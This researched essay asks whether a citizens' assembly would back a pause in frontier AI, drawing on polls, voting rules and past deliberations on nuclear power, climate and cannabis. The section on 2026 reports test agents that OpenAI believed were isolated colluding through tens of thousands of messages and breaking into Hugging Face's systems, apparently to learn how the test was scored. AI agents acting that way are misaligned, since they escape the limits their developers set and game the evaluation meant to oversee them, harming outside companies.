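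The survey also asked about an international treaty against weapons that can fire on targets without human control. One opposing argument was that limits on the United States and its allies would give enemies an advantage, and an assembly would hear a similar argument about a pause. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74 per cent still backed the treaty, down from 81 per cent in a similar survey in 2024. Support for the treaty was less stable than support for tests and audits of decision-making systems, where support changed by two points or less over the same period.

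This gives advocates of a pause some encouragement. But a treaty binds other countries as well, and people answered the survey alone, without having to persuade strangers. The programme also recruited them from online panels that anyone can join.

Participants in real deliberations about AI have mostly become more comfortable with the technology, as in the Swiss assembly and Stanford's forum on AI agents. The Harvard audience moved in the other direction after hearing Soares, and the choice of speakers may explain much of the difference. None of these events measured support for a pause.

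An assembly's voting rules could matter as much as its speakers. Suppose a convenor randomly draws forty members from a public that supports the Sanders and Casar bill by 68 to 25 per cent. About 27 members would support it at the start, ten would oppose it and three would be undecided. Under a simple majority, 21 votes would be enough, so seven supporters would have to change their minds for the bill to fail. But many assemblies look for much wider agreement. If the rule required 80 per cent, or 32 votes, the bill would fail unless some members were persuaded to support it. Only about 7 per cent of random draws would include 32 or more supporters. Independent safety standards, which had 86 per cent support in Quinnipiac's poll, would start with about 34 votes, enough to pass.

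Members must also agree on a text, and two who both told a pollster they supported a pause could easily vote against each other's drafts because they disagree about when it should end. The polls themselves use different conditions. Verasight's pause ends when stronger regulations are in place. The Future of Life Institute's ends when developers prove that advanced AI is safe, which might take decades or never happen. Quinnipiac's requires only a reliable way to evaluate safety.

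Assembly members could dispute many details of the Sanders and Casar bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A sceptical member could ask whether that covers systems already on sale. Individuals who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Some of the 68 per cent might support the bill less firmly after reading this, though others might think a ban without serious penalties is useless.

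### The arguments members would hear

The strongest argument against a pause in one country is that developers elsewhere could continue. If they are less careful, the pause could give them the lead without reducing the danger. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown on these grounds. The Sanders and Casar pause would end when an American regulator was ready, whatever other countries had done, although the bill would also make international agreements and export controls part of US policy.

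A supporter of the pause could reply that a leading country is far enough ahead to stop for a while, and that it can hardly ask others to stop if it won't. Neither speaker could prove their case, because it depends on how foreign governments and companies would respond.

The practical objection to a pause is that it would be hard to verify. A government can find large data centres by their electricity use and chip purchases, and a limit on training calculations gives inspectors a number to check. But as software improves, developers can build equally capable systems with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit gradually stops covering the systems it was meant to restrict. Checking a rival state is harder still. One participant in the AI Risk Inquiry, the self-selected group that called a pause ideal but unrealistic, complained in Peace Magazine that even the most knowledgeable people say "Let's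 stop it!" without offering a feasible way to do it. Assembly members would have the same complaint if the convenor invited someone to argue for a pause but nobody who could explain inspections.

The third objection is that a pause would mean losing benefits, and the best examples are in medicine. If more capable systems would speed up drug discovery, some people who are ill now would die because of a delay of several years. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey gave solving major social and scientific challenges as a leading reason to develop advanced AI. Supporters of a pause can answer that existing models would remain available and that the pause may not cover specialised medical systems, but they would have to concede that some benefits would arrive later.

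Their own main argument is that a government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can go back and impose one after a system has escaped human control for good. This makes caution reasonable even for members who think catastrophe unlikely, because they may still find a small chance of one too high. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan who wants a pause, told voters that even a 5 per cent chance was too much.

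Opponents can accept that argument and still vote no. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a pause, q the chance with one, L the harm from a catastrophe and C the loss from the delay. The pause is worthwhile if (p − q) × L is greater than C. A member may believe that L is enormous and p is 10 per cent, but that q is also 10 per cent because development would move abroad. The pause would then not reduce the risk, and if it moved development to more reckless companies, q might even be higher than p. So members would need to hear how much a pause would reduce the danger, as well as how dangerous AI is.

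Warnings from developers are probably the most striking testimony for supporters of a pause. Common Dreams quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also said that the risk from present models is low, which an opponent would quote as a reason not to stop yet.

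Members may be skeptical of such warnings. When Slingshot asked people about Elon Musk's statements on AI as an existential risk, several pointed out, without prompting, that he was warning about something he was also building. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust the companies may support a pause, but they may also see the warnings as advertising for powerful products. Warnings from researchers who have resigned are less open to that suspicion.

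### What 2026 would add

An assembly meeting now could consider a well-documented case of AI agents acting together outside their developer's limits, which earlier assemblies could not. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

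In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office uses the breach as its main example of companies losing control and says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident suggest that the company traced the attack to its agents nine days after it began. An opponent of the bill could say that this was a hacking test with faulty isolation, and that the remedy is better isolation. Assembly members could reasonably accept either interpretation of the same facts.

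The companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes halting part of its training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Meanwhile, company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development so that regulation could catch up.

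Supporters of a pause see these events as an answer to the complaint that stopping is impossible. The companies' leaders have said the pace is too fast and have stopped training when they were worried enough. A law would require every developer to stop training, as two already have.

The same events could persuade a member that no law is necessary, because the companies noticed a problem, stopped and began to fix it. 최 notes that the day before Quinnipiac published its poll, President Trump announced an agreement with AI companies based on self-regulation. A member who wants to avoid heavy legislation would find that reassuring.

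The reassurance is weaker than it looks, because each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to restart, and its competitors could carry on. Companies can also drop voluntary commitments. Sanders's office notes that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, but TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped that pledge. Assembly members who never heard this would probably give the companies too much credit.

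Overall public opinion has hardly reacted to the summer's events. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's March finding that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share holding that view at 63 per cent in February, and in an Associated Press and NORC poll published by the Los Angeles Times in October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. The pollsters worded their questions differently, but there is no sign of a surge in concern. Opposition to new local data centres did rise from 65 to 72 per cent between March and September, though people oppose data centres for many reasons.

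Members who study the breach in detail might still react more strongly, but not necessarily by supporting a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents harming it. An assembly with similar views might blame OpenAI's management for the breach and recommend liability and inspections.

### Voting a pause down, or preferring something milder

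The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI by three to one, but preferred that ban to no regulation by more than three to one. An assembly with the same opinions would therefore reject a ban if its ballot offered standards and support one if the only alternative was no regulation. The institute also found that support for banning a local data centre fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a centre with mandatory safeguards instead of one with no rules specific to AI.

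Any vote against a pause counts as a rejection here, but its meaning depends on what members supported instead. If they chose compulsory standards, they accepted that the danger justifies restricting AI companies.

Some standards would have the effect of a pause. For example, members might recommend that no company may train a more capable system until it has shown a regulator that people can control it. If no company could show this, development would stop without a vote for a pause. If the regulator instead had to prove a system dangerous before intervening, development would continue until it did. Members might spend only a few minutes on who carries the burden of proof, but that choice could matter more than whether their report uses the word "pause".

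The campaign for a pause would suffer a real defeat only if members preferred the present arrangements to a pause, or opposed a pause even if every other country joined it. American polls give little reason to expect either, since at most 23 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to keep their current pace or go faster. Nobody has yet tested either possibility with a group that has heard the arguments for and against a pause.

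## What happened when other sponsors and campaigners got results they did not want?

No randomly chosen assembly has yet voted on a pause in AI development, so the evidence on how an unwelcome verdict affects the losing side comes from other subjects. Between 2016 and 2023, two governments and two groups of campaigners got disappointing results on nuclear reactors, nuclear waste, climate change and cannabis. Both governments gave way on the question they had asked. Later events depended more on party politics than on the verdicts.

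### South Korea: two reactors saved, and a phase-out too

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 after promising to phase out coal and nuclear power. The country's 24 reactors generated about a third of its electricity. Moon announced that it would build no more and would close the existing ones at the end of their designed lives. He had also said he would cancel two unfinished reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but they were almost 30 per cent complete, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that builders had already spent 1,600 billion won (about $1.4 billion). Once in office, he suspended construction and handed the decision to a public deliberation, the first on a national policy according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea's 'unstable' nuclear energy policy* (2023).

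The process was a deliberative poll, although some reports called the participants a jury. A state commission recruited about 500 people, gave them a briefing book in which supporters and opponents of the reactors set out their cases, and surveyed them several times over three months. On 20 October 2017 the commission's head announced that 471 participants had voted 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to finish the reactors (Jung 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

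The commission had also asked about nuclear power in general, and a majority wanted the country to use less of it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The commission therefore made two recommendations, which the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes as resuming construction and gradually reducing nuclear power's share of electricity. These are compatible, because someone can think it wasteful to abandon construction after spending $1.4 billion on it and still not want more reactors built.

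Moon accepted the result within two days. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes him asking people who had supported his pledge to do the same. He had promised in advance to respect the verdict, which probably improved the deliberation. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compared two Korean deliberations on nuclear policy and argue that the method works better when participants can expect the government to accept the outcome. But a sponsor that promises this in advance can't easily ignore a result it dislikes.

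Supporters of nuclear power cited the vote immediately. On the day of the announcement, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, published *South Korean public gives strong support for construction of new reactors* (2017). The title could mislead anyone who did not know that the reactors were already almost a third built. The Korean campaign group 원자력살리기국민연대 went further. Its press release welcoming the recommendation, *신고리 5,6호기 공론화위 권고안 대환영* (2017), interpreted the vote as encouragement to keep building reactors at a steady rate and pointed out that support for construction had risen with each survey. Japanese news reports said the Korean public had rejected the phase-out itself, although most participants had wanted less nuclear power.

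Moon was able to continue the phase-out for more than four years after the vote. The Carnegie Endowment had expected the mixed verdict to give his long-term plan some legitimacy at home. The phase-out ended after the 2022 election. According to the World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*, Yoon Suk-yeol won the presidency that March on a platform that rejected the phase-out, and his government approved a plan for two more reactors in June 2023. Construction of the first began in May 2025.

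Opponents of nuclear power have not recovered since. Lee Jae Myung, a later president from Moon's party, has kept the plan for two more large reactors by 2038, according to World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea*. Financial News (2026) reported two polls for his climate and energy ministry in which 69.5 and 61.9 per cent wanted construction to go ahead. The 2017 vote may have shown politicians that nuclear power was more popular than they had thought. But the same participants also backed Moon's general direction, so the vote alone does not explain the reversal. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, compare public participation on nuclear energy in South Korea and Taiwan, and their title suggests that party politics may be part of the explanation.

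The second question mattered most for a campaigner who wants a pause. If the commission had asked only about Shin-Kori 5 and 6, Moon's opponents could have presented 59.5 per cent as the public's view of nuclear power. Similarly, if an assembly voted only on a pause and rejected it, opponents could present the result as a rejection of caution about AI in general.

### South Australia: a government loses its project

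South Australia's government was interested in earning money by storing other countries' nuclear waste. In May 2016, a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) had recommended that the state pursue the idea, estimating that it could bring in $100 billion more than it cost. Weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s had already contaminated land in the state, as Barry (2025) recalls in *Reclaiming the normative power of law*, and that land is home to several Aboriginal peoples.

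The premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted the public to have a visible part in the decision. A jury of 52 randomly selected people first read the commission's report and listed the issues that the whole state should discuss. Officials then toured 120 places to gather opinions. A jury of 328 then met in Adelaide for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses. It considered under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store and dispose of foreign waste. That wording let jurors refuse outright, and two thirds of them did so on 6 November 2016.

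A representative survey of 4,000 South Australians had given Weatherill a more favourable result, with 43 per cent in favour of pursuing a waste facility and 37 per cent against. In his official response nine days after the verdict, recorded in the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016), he mentioned both the survey and the jury's verdict. He described the jury as opposed to the proposal "in its current form", although most members had rejected the idea under any circumstances. He said the government would not change policy or the law for now, but that the discussion should continue and that only a referendum could settle it.

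The survey did not save the project. By Weatherill's account, the opposition Liberal Party had withdrawn its support within days of the verdict, the week before he responded to it. The verdict may have been the Liberals' reason for pulling out, or only an excuse. In June 2017, seven months after the vote, Weatherill declared the plan "dead", according to InDaily's *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*. He said it had no prospect of working without support from both main parties, and he did not expect it to return for a very long time. He did not regret using the jury.

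Opponents of the dump used the jury's verdict in their campaign, slightly exaggerating a result that already favoured them. *Loud and Clear*, a campaign document, reported that 70 per cent of jurors had refused the plan, just above a quotation from the jury's own report that gave the share as two thirds.

People who wanted the project blamed the jury process. Ben Heard, a nuclear advocate, questioned the expertise of the economists who testified, and his *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list* (2016) warned of an economic tragedy for the state. In InDaily's *Inside the chaos and bias of the citizens jury* (2016), an expert witness who had long supported this form of democracy criticised the jury, based partly on a day spent with the jurors but mostly on what the witness later learned about the process.

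The organisers also thought parts of the process had gone wrong. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) reviewed the process for the newDemocracy Foundation, which had overseen it. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no whatever they heard, and the organisers noted about 30 comments from others who felt intimidated. The government had given the organisers six months for a project that needed about two years. Sessions overran, leaving less time for drafting. Carson thought seven separate juries of 40 to 50 people, brought together at the end, would have worked better than one of 328.

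The most important failure came from the government. Its agency had distributed material to the public that seemed to promote the waste facility, and jurors showed it to facilitators as proof that ministers had already decided. On the first day, speakers spent their time explaining how the royal commission had worked instead of what the state would build. Weatherill told parliament that the jury's objections were mainly about trust. Jurors did not believe the economic modelling, and they doubted that a government could run such a site.

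Carson presents the verdict as proof that a citizens' jury is not a rubber stamp, because a government convened this one and did not get the result it wanted. Barry, writing nine years later, recalls that the minority wrote its own report and that the majority heckled them as they presented it. He says that for many people it was the day "the deliberative dream died". Someone who wants to discredit an assembly on AI could cite the same jury, even if they had no interest in nuclear waste.

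### United Kingdom: the assembly campaigners wanted, with the wrong question

Two of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion's three demands were net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025 and a citizens' assembly whose decisions would lead the government. Gail Bradbrook, one of the movement's founders, told MPs that an assembly should examine how feasible the 2025 target was and which policies it would require, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

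Six parliamentary committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK but asked it a different question. Its members, about a hundred people, had to recommend how the country should meet the government's existing target of net zero by 2050. In January 2020, two days before they first met, Extinction Rebellion (2020) complained that ministers could ignore the assembly and that members could not change the target date. The movement still called it a small step in the right direction and promised not to interfere.

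When the assembly reported in September 2020, Extinction Rebellion complained mainly about the assembly's remit. Marijn van de Geer, of its citizens' assembly working group, said that the 2050 target gave only a 50 per cent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. She argued that members had not received a full picture of how urgently emissions needed to fall, because the organisers had framed everything around that target. She also objected that nobody had asked whether countries responsible for more emissions should stop emitting sooner.

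Members may have noticed the limit themselves. McCarthy, in *The government's 2050 net-zero target will set us up for guaranteed failure*, says they asked for a second assembly to decide whether the country needed a much earlier deadline. He considers this their most important recommendation, but he is a columnist who wanted an earlier date, so his ranking is not neutral. If he describes the request accurately, members can challenge the remit they are given.

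It is hard to call the result a defeat for Extinction Rebellion's 2025 target, because members never had the chance to choose it. Supporters of the 2050 date could say that informed citizens had planned for it, but members did so because Parliament told them to. Attacks on the assembly's authority came largely from opponents of the policy, such as Net Zero Watch, which argued that it was a dangerous mistake to treat the findings as a mandate, or even as a reflection of public opinion. Campaigners who wanted faster action said that members had answered the wrong question.

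The movement reacted differently in Scotland, where its representatives left the group that helped oversee the country's own climate assembly, The Herald reported. The Scottish government said it was disappointed and defended its 2045 target, five years ahead of the UK's, as the limit of what Scotland could achieve. The campaigners had little influence over the target date in either country, but in Britain they kept enough distance to criticise the assembly's remit without having to disown its members.

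Britain kept its 2050 target, and Extinction Rebellion's 2025 date passed. Frieda Lurken carried the demand for assemblies from Extinction Rebellion to Pull the Plug, which wants assemblies on AI to make decisions that bind the government. Binding decisions would remove one of Extinction Rebellion's two objections from January 2020, that ministers could ignore the result. The other objection, about who writes the question, would remain, because whoever commissions a binding assembly may still write it.

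Climate assemblies in general offer some encouragement to campaigners who fear a timid public. *Citizens climate assemblies* (2021), by CAST, a research centre at Cardiff University, reports that members often backed more far-reaching policies than polls or politicians' assumptions suggested were possible. It adds that an assembly's design has an important influence on its recommendations, which was Extinction Rebellion's point.

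### Ireland: a lead of thirteen votes, then a loss by one

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use voted in October 2023 on what the state should do about people who possess drugs for personal use. Official figures from the Citizens' Assembly show that 74 of 87 members voted against keeping the existing approach. Members then ranked five options for each group of drugs.

In each round, counters eliminated the option with the fewest votes and transferred its ballots to those voters' next choices. The figures for cannabis were as follows.

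| Option | First count | Second count | Third count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalisation and regulation | 36 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Comprehensive health-led approach | 23 | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Status quo | 10 | 13 | 13 | eliminated |
| Tolerance | 9 | 9 | eliminated | – |
| Health diversion | 8 | eliminated | – | – |
| Ballots with no further preference | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Legalisation led by 13 votes on first preferences but lost by one. If the organisers had asked members to choose one option, legalisation would have won with 42 per cent. Both methods are legitimate. Supporters of the other four options split their votes, and most of those who ranked a second choice preferred the health-led approach, which would deal with possession through health services instead of the criminal courts. Among members whose ballots were still with the status quo at the last stage, seven had the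 health-led approach as their next available choice and none had legalisation.

Some members were unhappy with the vote. The Journal reported that one woman told the chair that the organisers had not explained it properly, and that several people had marked only one option. Incomplete ballots probably did not cost legalisation the result, even though nine dropped out and the margin was one vote. All nine dropped out when health diversion or the status quo was eliminated, and none of the ballots that did transfer at those two stages went to legalisation, so fuller ballots would more likely have widened the gap. But one eligible member did not vote and another spoiled the paper, and one more vote for legalisation would have produced a tie.

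Opponents of legalisation can say that informed citizens considered it and rejected it. Crainn, which campaigns for cannabis reform, responded in its *Statement on the Citizens' Assembly* that the remit had prevented a full discussion. It also argued that the recommendation was broad enough for parliament to include legal sale within a health-led policy, as Germany had treated regulation as a health measure. Crainn preferred a 2022 inquiry by a parliamentary committee, which had wider terms of reference.

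Crainn was partly right about the remit. The organisers ruled medicinal cannabis and psilocybin out of scope, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Draft Ballot Paper 9*, which proposed passing submissions on them to a parliamentary committee. But members did consider legalising cannabis for personal use, and the remit does not explain why 39 ballots ended up against it.

The cannabis vote didn't change the law. RTÉ reported that the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, would have to work out the legal complexities. That gave legalisation campaigners another chance to make their case, and the one-vote margin was more useful to them there than a heavy defeat would have been. They could also point out that a large majority of members agreed with them that the existing approach should be abandoned.

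An assembly that considers several policies for frontier AI could produce the same pattern. If its ballot listed a pause, licensing, compulsory testing, voluntary commitments and no new rules, a pause could win the most first preferences and still lose, because people who want testing or licensing may rank each other's policies above it. Campaigners for a pause could then cite the first-preference vote while their opponents cited the final result.

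### Winners who had expected to lose

In South Korea and South Australia, the side that eventually won had distrusted the process beforehand.

In a press release of 24 September 2017, a month before their side won, the Korean delegation arguing for the reactors said the commission had seriously damaged the fairness of the process (신고리 5,6호기 공론화위원회 건설재개 측 대표단, 2017). The delegation objected that the commission had asked ministries to stop government-funded institutes and the state nuclear operator from helping its side, while the government went on promoting its nuclear phase-out.

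Four days later the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) attacked the briefing book. The two sides had agreed to print each other's objections as footnotes when they could not agree on a fact. By the society's count, supporters of construction raised 19 objections to the opponents' text, and the opponents accepted two, printed five as footnotes and left the other 12 disputed claims unchanged. After the vote, the Korean campaign group that had welcomed the result thanked the participants for judging wisely despite a great deal of distorted information.

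The roles were reversed in South Australia, where a citizens' jury rejected a plan for a nuclear waste dump. In *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, the anti-nuclear campaigner Jim Green describes the jury as part of the government's attempt to manufacture support. A writer in Eureka Street had been suspicious of the invitation, with its beautiful script and talk of partnership. Some doubts came from the industry's side too. Before the final weekend, World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* put the word "randomly" in quotation marks, because people had to opt in before the draw. Carson found that about 5 per cent of jurors had strong views, roughly the proportion one would expect in the wider community.

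Both winners gained because the verdict went against the sponsor's known wishes. Opponents of the waste plan could say the premier's own jury had rejected it, and nobody could accuse them of choosing the jurors. A yes would have been easier to dismiss, because critics were ready to say the government had arranged it.

Campaigners on AI face the same asymmetry. If PauseAI funded an assembly and the members endorsed a pause, ministers could say that PauseAI had paid for that result. They would find it much harder to dismiss the same verdict from an assembly convened by a ministry keen on AI growth. The worst result for PauseAI would be a vote against a pause by an assembly it had sponsored, since PauseAI could hardly complain about the organisers.

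These two cases show that suspicion of a sponsor is a weak reason to assume that an assembly's members will do what the sponsor wants. They don't show how often an assembly that campaigners fear turns out well for them. Campaigners who go on to lose also complain beforehand, so the complaints predict little.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Members in these cases also had to judge facts, but they had more evidence than an assembly on frontier risk would have. The Korean participants were deciding about a technology their country already used in 24 reactors. The Irish members could look at other countries' drug laws. Extinction Rebellion could quantify its objection to the 2050 target and argue that members should have heard it. Experts on AI disagree so widely about the risk of catastrophe that no organiser could give members a figure that both sides accept.

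The Korean footnote rule is a sensible way to handle a disputed claim, but it would be less useful for AI. A footnote can direct readers to records of a disputed accident, but when the dispute is about what a system that doesn't exist yet will do, it can only note the disagreement. An assembly on AI would therefore depend more on whom its members trusted.

Jurors in South Australia had to assess a forecast of income over many decades, and many rejected it because they distrusted the people behind it. Similar distrust could help or hurt advocates of an AI pause, since assembly members who distrust AI companies may doubt the companies' warnings as well as their assurances.

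The two nuclear votes also differed in whether work had begun. South Australians refused a project that nobody had started to build, so they gave up only income they had hoped for. The Koreans chose to finish work already under way. A pause on frontier AI is closer to the Korean decision, since companies have already spent heavily and people use the products. Two votes can't establish a general preference for finishing what has begun, but campaigners should be wary of using the South Australian refusal to predict how an assembly would vote on a pause. The Australian jurors also didn't have to worry that another state would store the waste less carefully if they refused. The strongest objection to a national pause is a similar worry, that other countries would develop AI less carefully.

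The wider public may also not accept lay members' judgement on such a technical subject. In *Technical issues and engagement processes*, a study of support for citizen and expert deliberation on nuclear waste, Reedy, Anderson and Nowlin begin by noting that it is unclear whether people trust their fellow citizens to make decisions.

None of the four assemblies dismissed the danger it was discussing. The Korean participants who voted to finish the reactors also voted for less nuclear power, and the Irish members who turned down legalisation wanted drug use treated as a health matter. The four cases are therefore evidence of what happens when an assembly omits or rejects something that sponsors or campaigners wanted, but only weak evidence of what would happen if an assembly decided that extinction risk is not real.

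| Case | Verdict | Losing side | Use against it | What followed | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017 | 59.5% to 40.5% to finish two reactors; majority for less nuclear power | Government and opponents of the reactors | Quoted the same day, sometimes as a vote against the whole phase-out | Reactors resumed; phase-out lasted until a change of president in 2022 | Closely for a rejected pause, because work was under way; less for disputed facts, because reactors have a long record |
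| South Australia, 2016 | Two thirds against storing foreign waste under any circumstances | Government | Quoted at once by opponents of the dump; still cited in 2025 as a failure of the method | Premier declared the plan dead after seven months; no recovery | Closely for distrust of forecasts and sponsors; poorly as a guide to a pause, because refusal was cheap |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | No vote on 2025; members planned for 2050 | Extinction Rebellion | Little sign of it; opponents of net zero attacked the assembly instead | 2050 target stayed; demand for assemblies survived and spread to AI | Closely for an omission caused by the remit; less on facts, because climate science offered agreed numbers |
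| Ireland, 2023 | 39 to 38 for a health-led approach over legalising cannabis | Supporters of legalisation | Available to opponents, but weakened by the one-vote margin | Law left to parliament; campaigners argued that the result allowed regulation | Closely for a ballot with several remedies; poorly for whether a danger is real |

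## Would a verdict that dismisses extinction risk be cited against the safety agenda?

The closest precedent for an assembly that dismisses extinction risk is a 2022 forecasting tournament. Skilled forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at about an eighth of AI specialists' estimate, and critics of the safety agenda soon cited the result.

### A tournament with an unwelcome answer

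The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, called the event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One organiser was Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had found that some people predict political events much more accurately than others, and who calls the best of them superforecasters. The institute's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for a good deal of research on AI risk, so it would be hard to claim that the AI industry had bought a reassuring answer.

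According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists took part in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups argued again and revised their answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Like assembly members, they had time to learn and argue before they answered, but the organisers had chosen them for skill or knowledge rather than by lot.

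Nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for persuading others, for predicting smaller events on the way to a disaster, and for guessing what other participants would forecast. They defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
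|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The figures in the first two rows come from specialists in all the tournament's subjects, and those in the last two come from AI specialists. Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25 per cent or less, which was lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate, while another quarter put it at 12 per cent or more.

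Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views despite months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent, about five times their figure for nuclear war. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A minister who quoted 0.38 per cent as a reason to do nothing would be misrepresenting the forecasters. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

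### Who used the low figures, and who replied

The institute published its results in July 2023, and two outlets reported them fairly. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* said in its subheading that superforecasters were more optimistic than AI experts. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* repeated the magazine's numbers for both groups.

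Others drew stronger conclusions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. In a discussion on its forum, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one commenter argued that everyone should revise their view of AI risk because superforecasters had proved significantly better at prediction than specialists. Another thought that AI safety researchers had financial and status incentives to exaggerate the risk.

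Some of the replies did not help the advocates. One participant noted that 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That might explain the gap between the two groups' estimates, but it would also suggest that the specialists' 3 per cent was too high. Others cited Samotsvety, a rival forecasting group with a strong record, which had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming no earlier disaster. But only 13 people produced that figure, and humans could survive a takeover.

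The wording of the question may also have mattered. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when researchers asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the effect would be smaller among forecasters and specialists used to probabilities. Members of a citizens' assembly would resemble the public, so if a convenor asked them to put a number on extinction risk, the format of the question could determine whether their answer looked like a warning or a dismissal.

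The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, gave the fullest response from someone alarmed about AI. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, he decided that bad incentives, foolish forecasters and outdated forecasts did not explain much of the gap. He was more impressed by the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI who took part. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

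Objections like these can discredit the people who raise them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten later wrote that people alarmed about AI had judged the experiment a failure because the superforecasters had not come round to their view, and gave this as a reason not to take their arguments seriously. Campaigners who criticised an assembly only after it had dismissed extinction risk would invite the same response, even if their criticisms were correct.

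The most careful use of the tournament against the safety agenda questioned the reliability of all its forecasts rather than citing the low figure. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, praises the tournament as the best exercise of its kind but points out that the high end of the specialists' range is at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'. Forecasters had no past cases to count and no tested theory to reason from, so the paper concludes that their numbers are guesses that governments should not act on.

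The critics quoted here are academics and people arguing online. A government looking for an excuse not to act would have found the tournament awkward to cite, because the specialists' higher estimate of extinction risk appeared beside the superforecasters' lower one. An assembly usually issues one set of conclusions, so opponents of the safety agenda could quote a dismissal on its own unless dissenting members also wrote a report.

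### How the forecasts have aged

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

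| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

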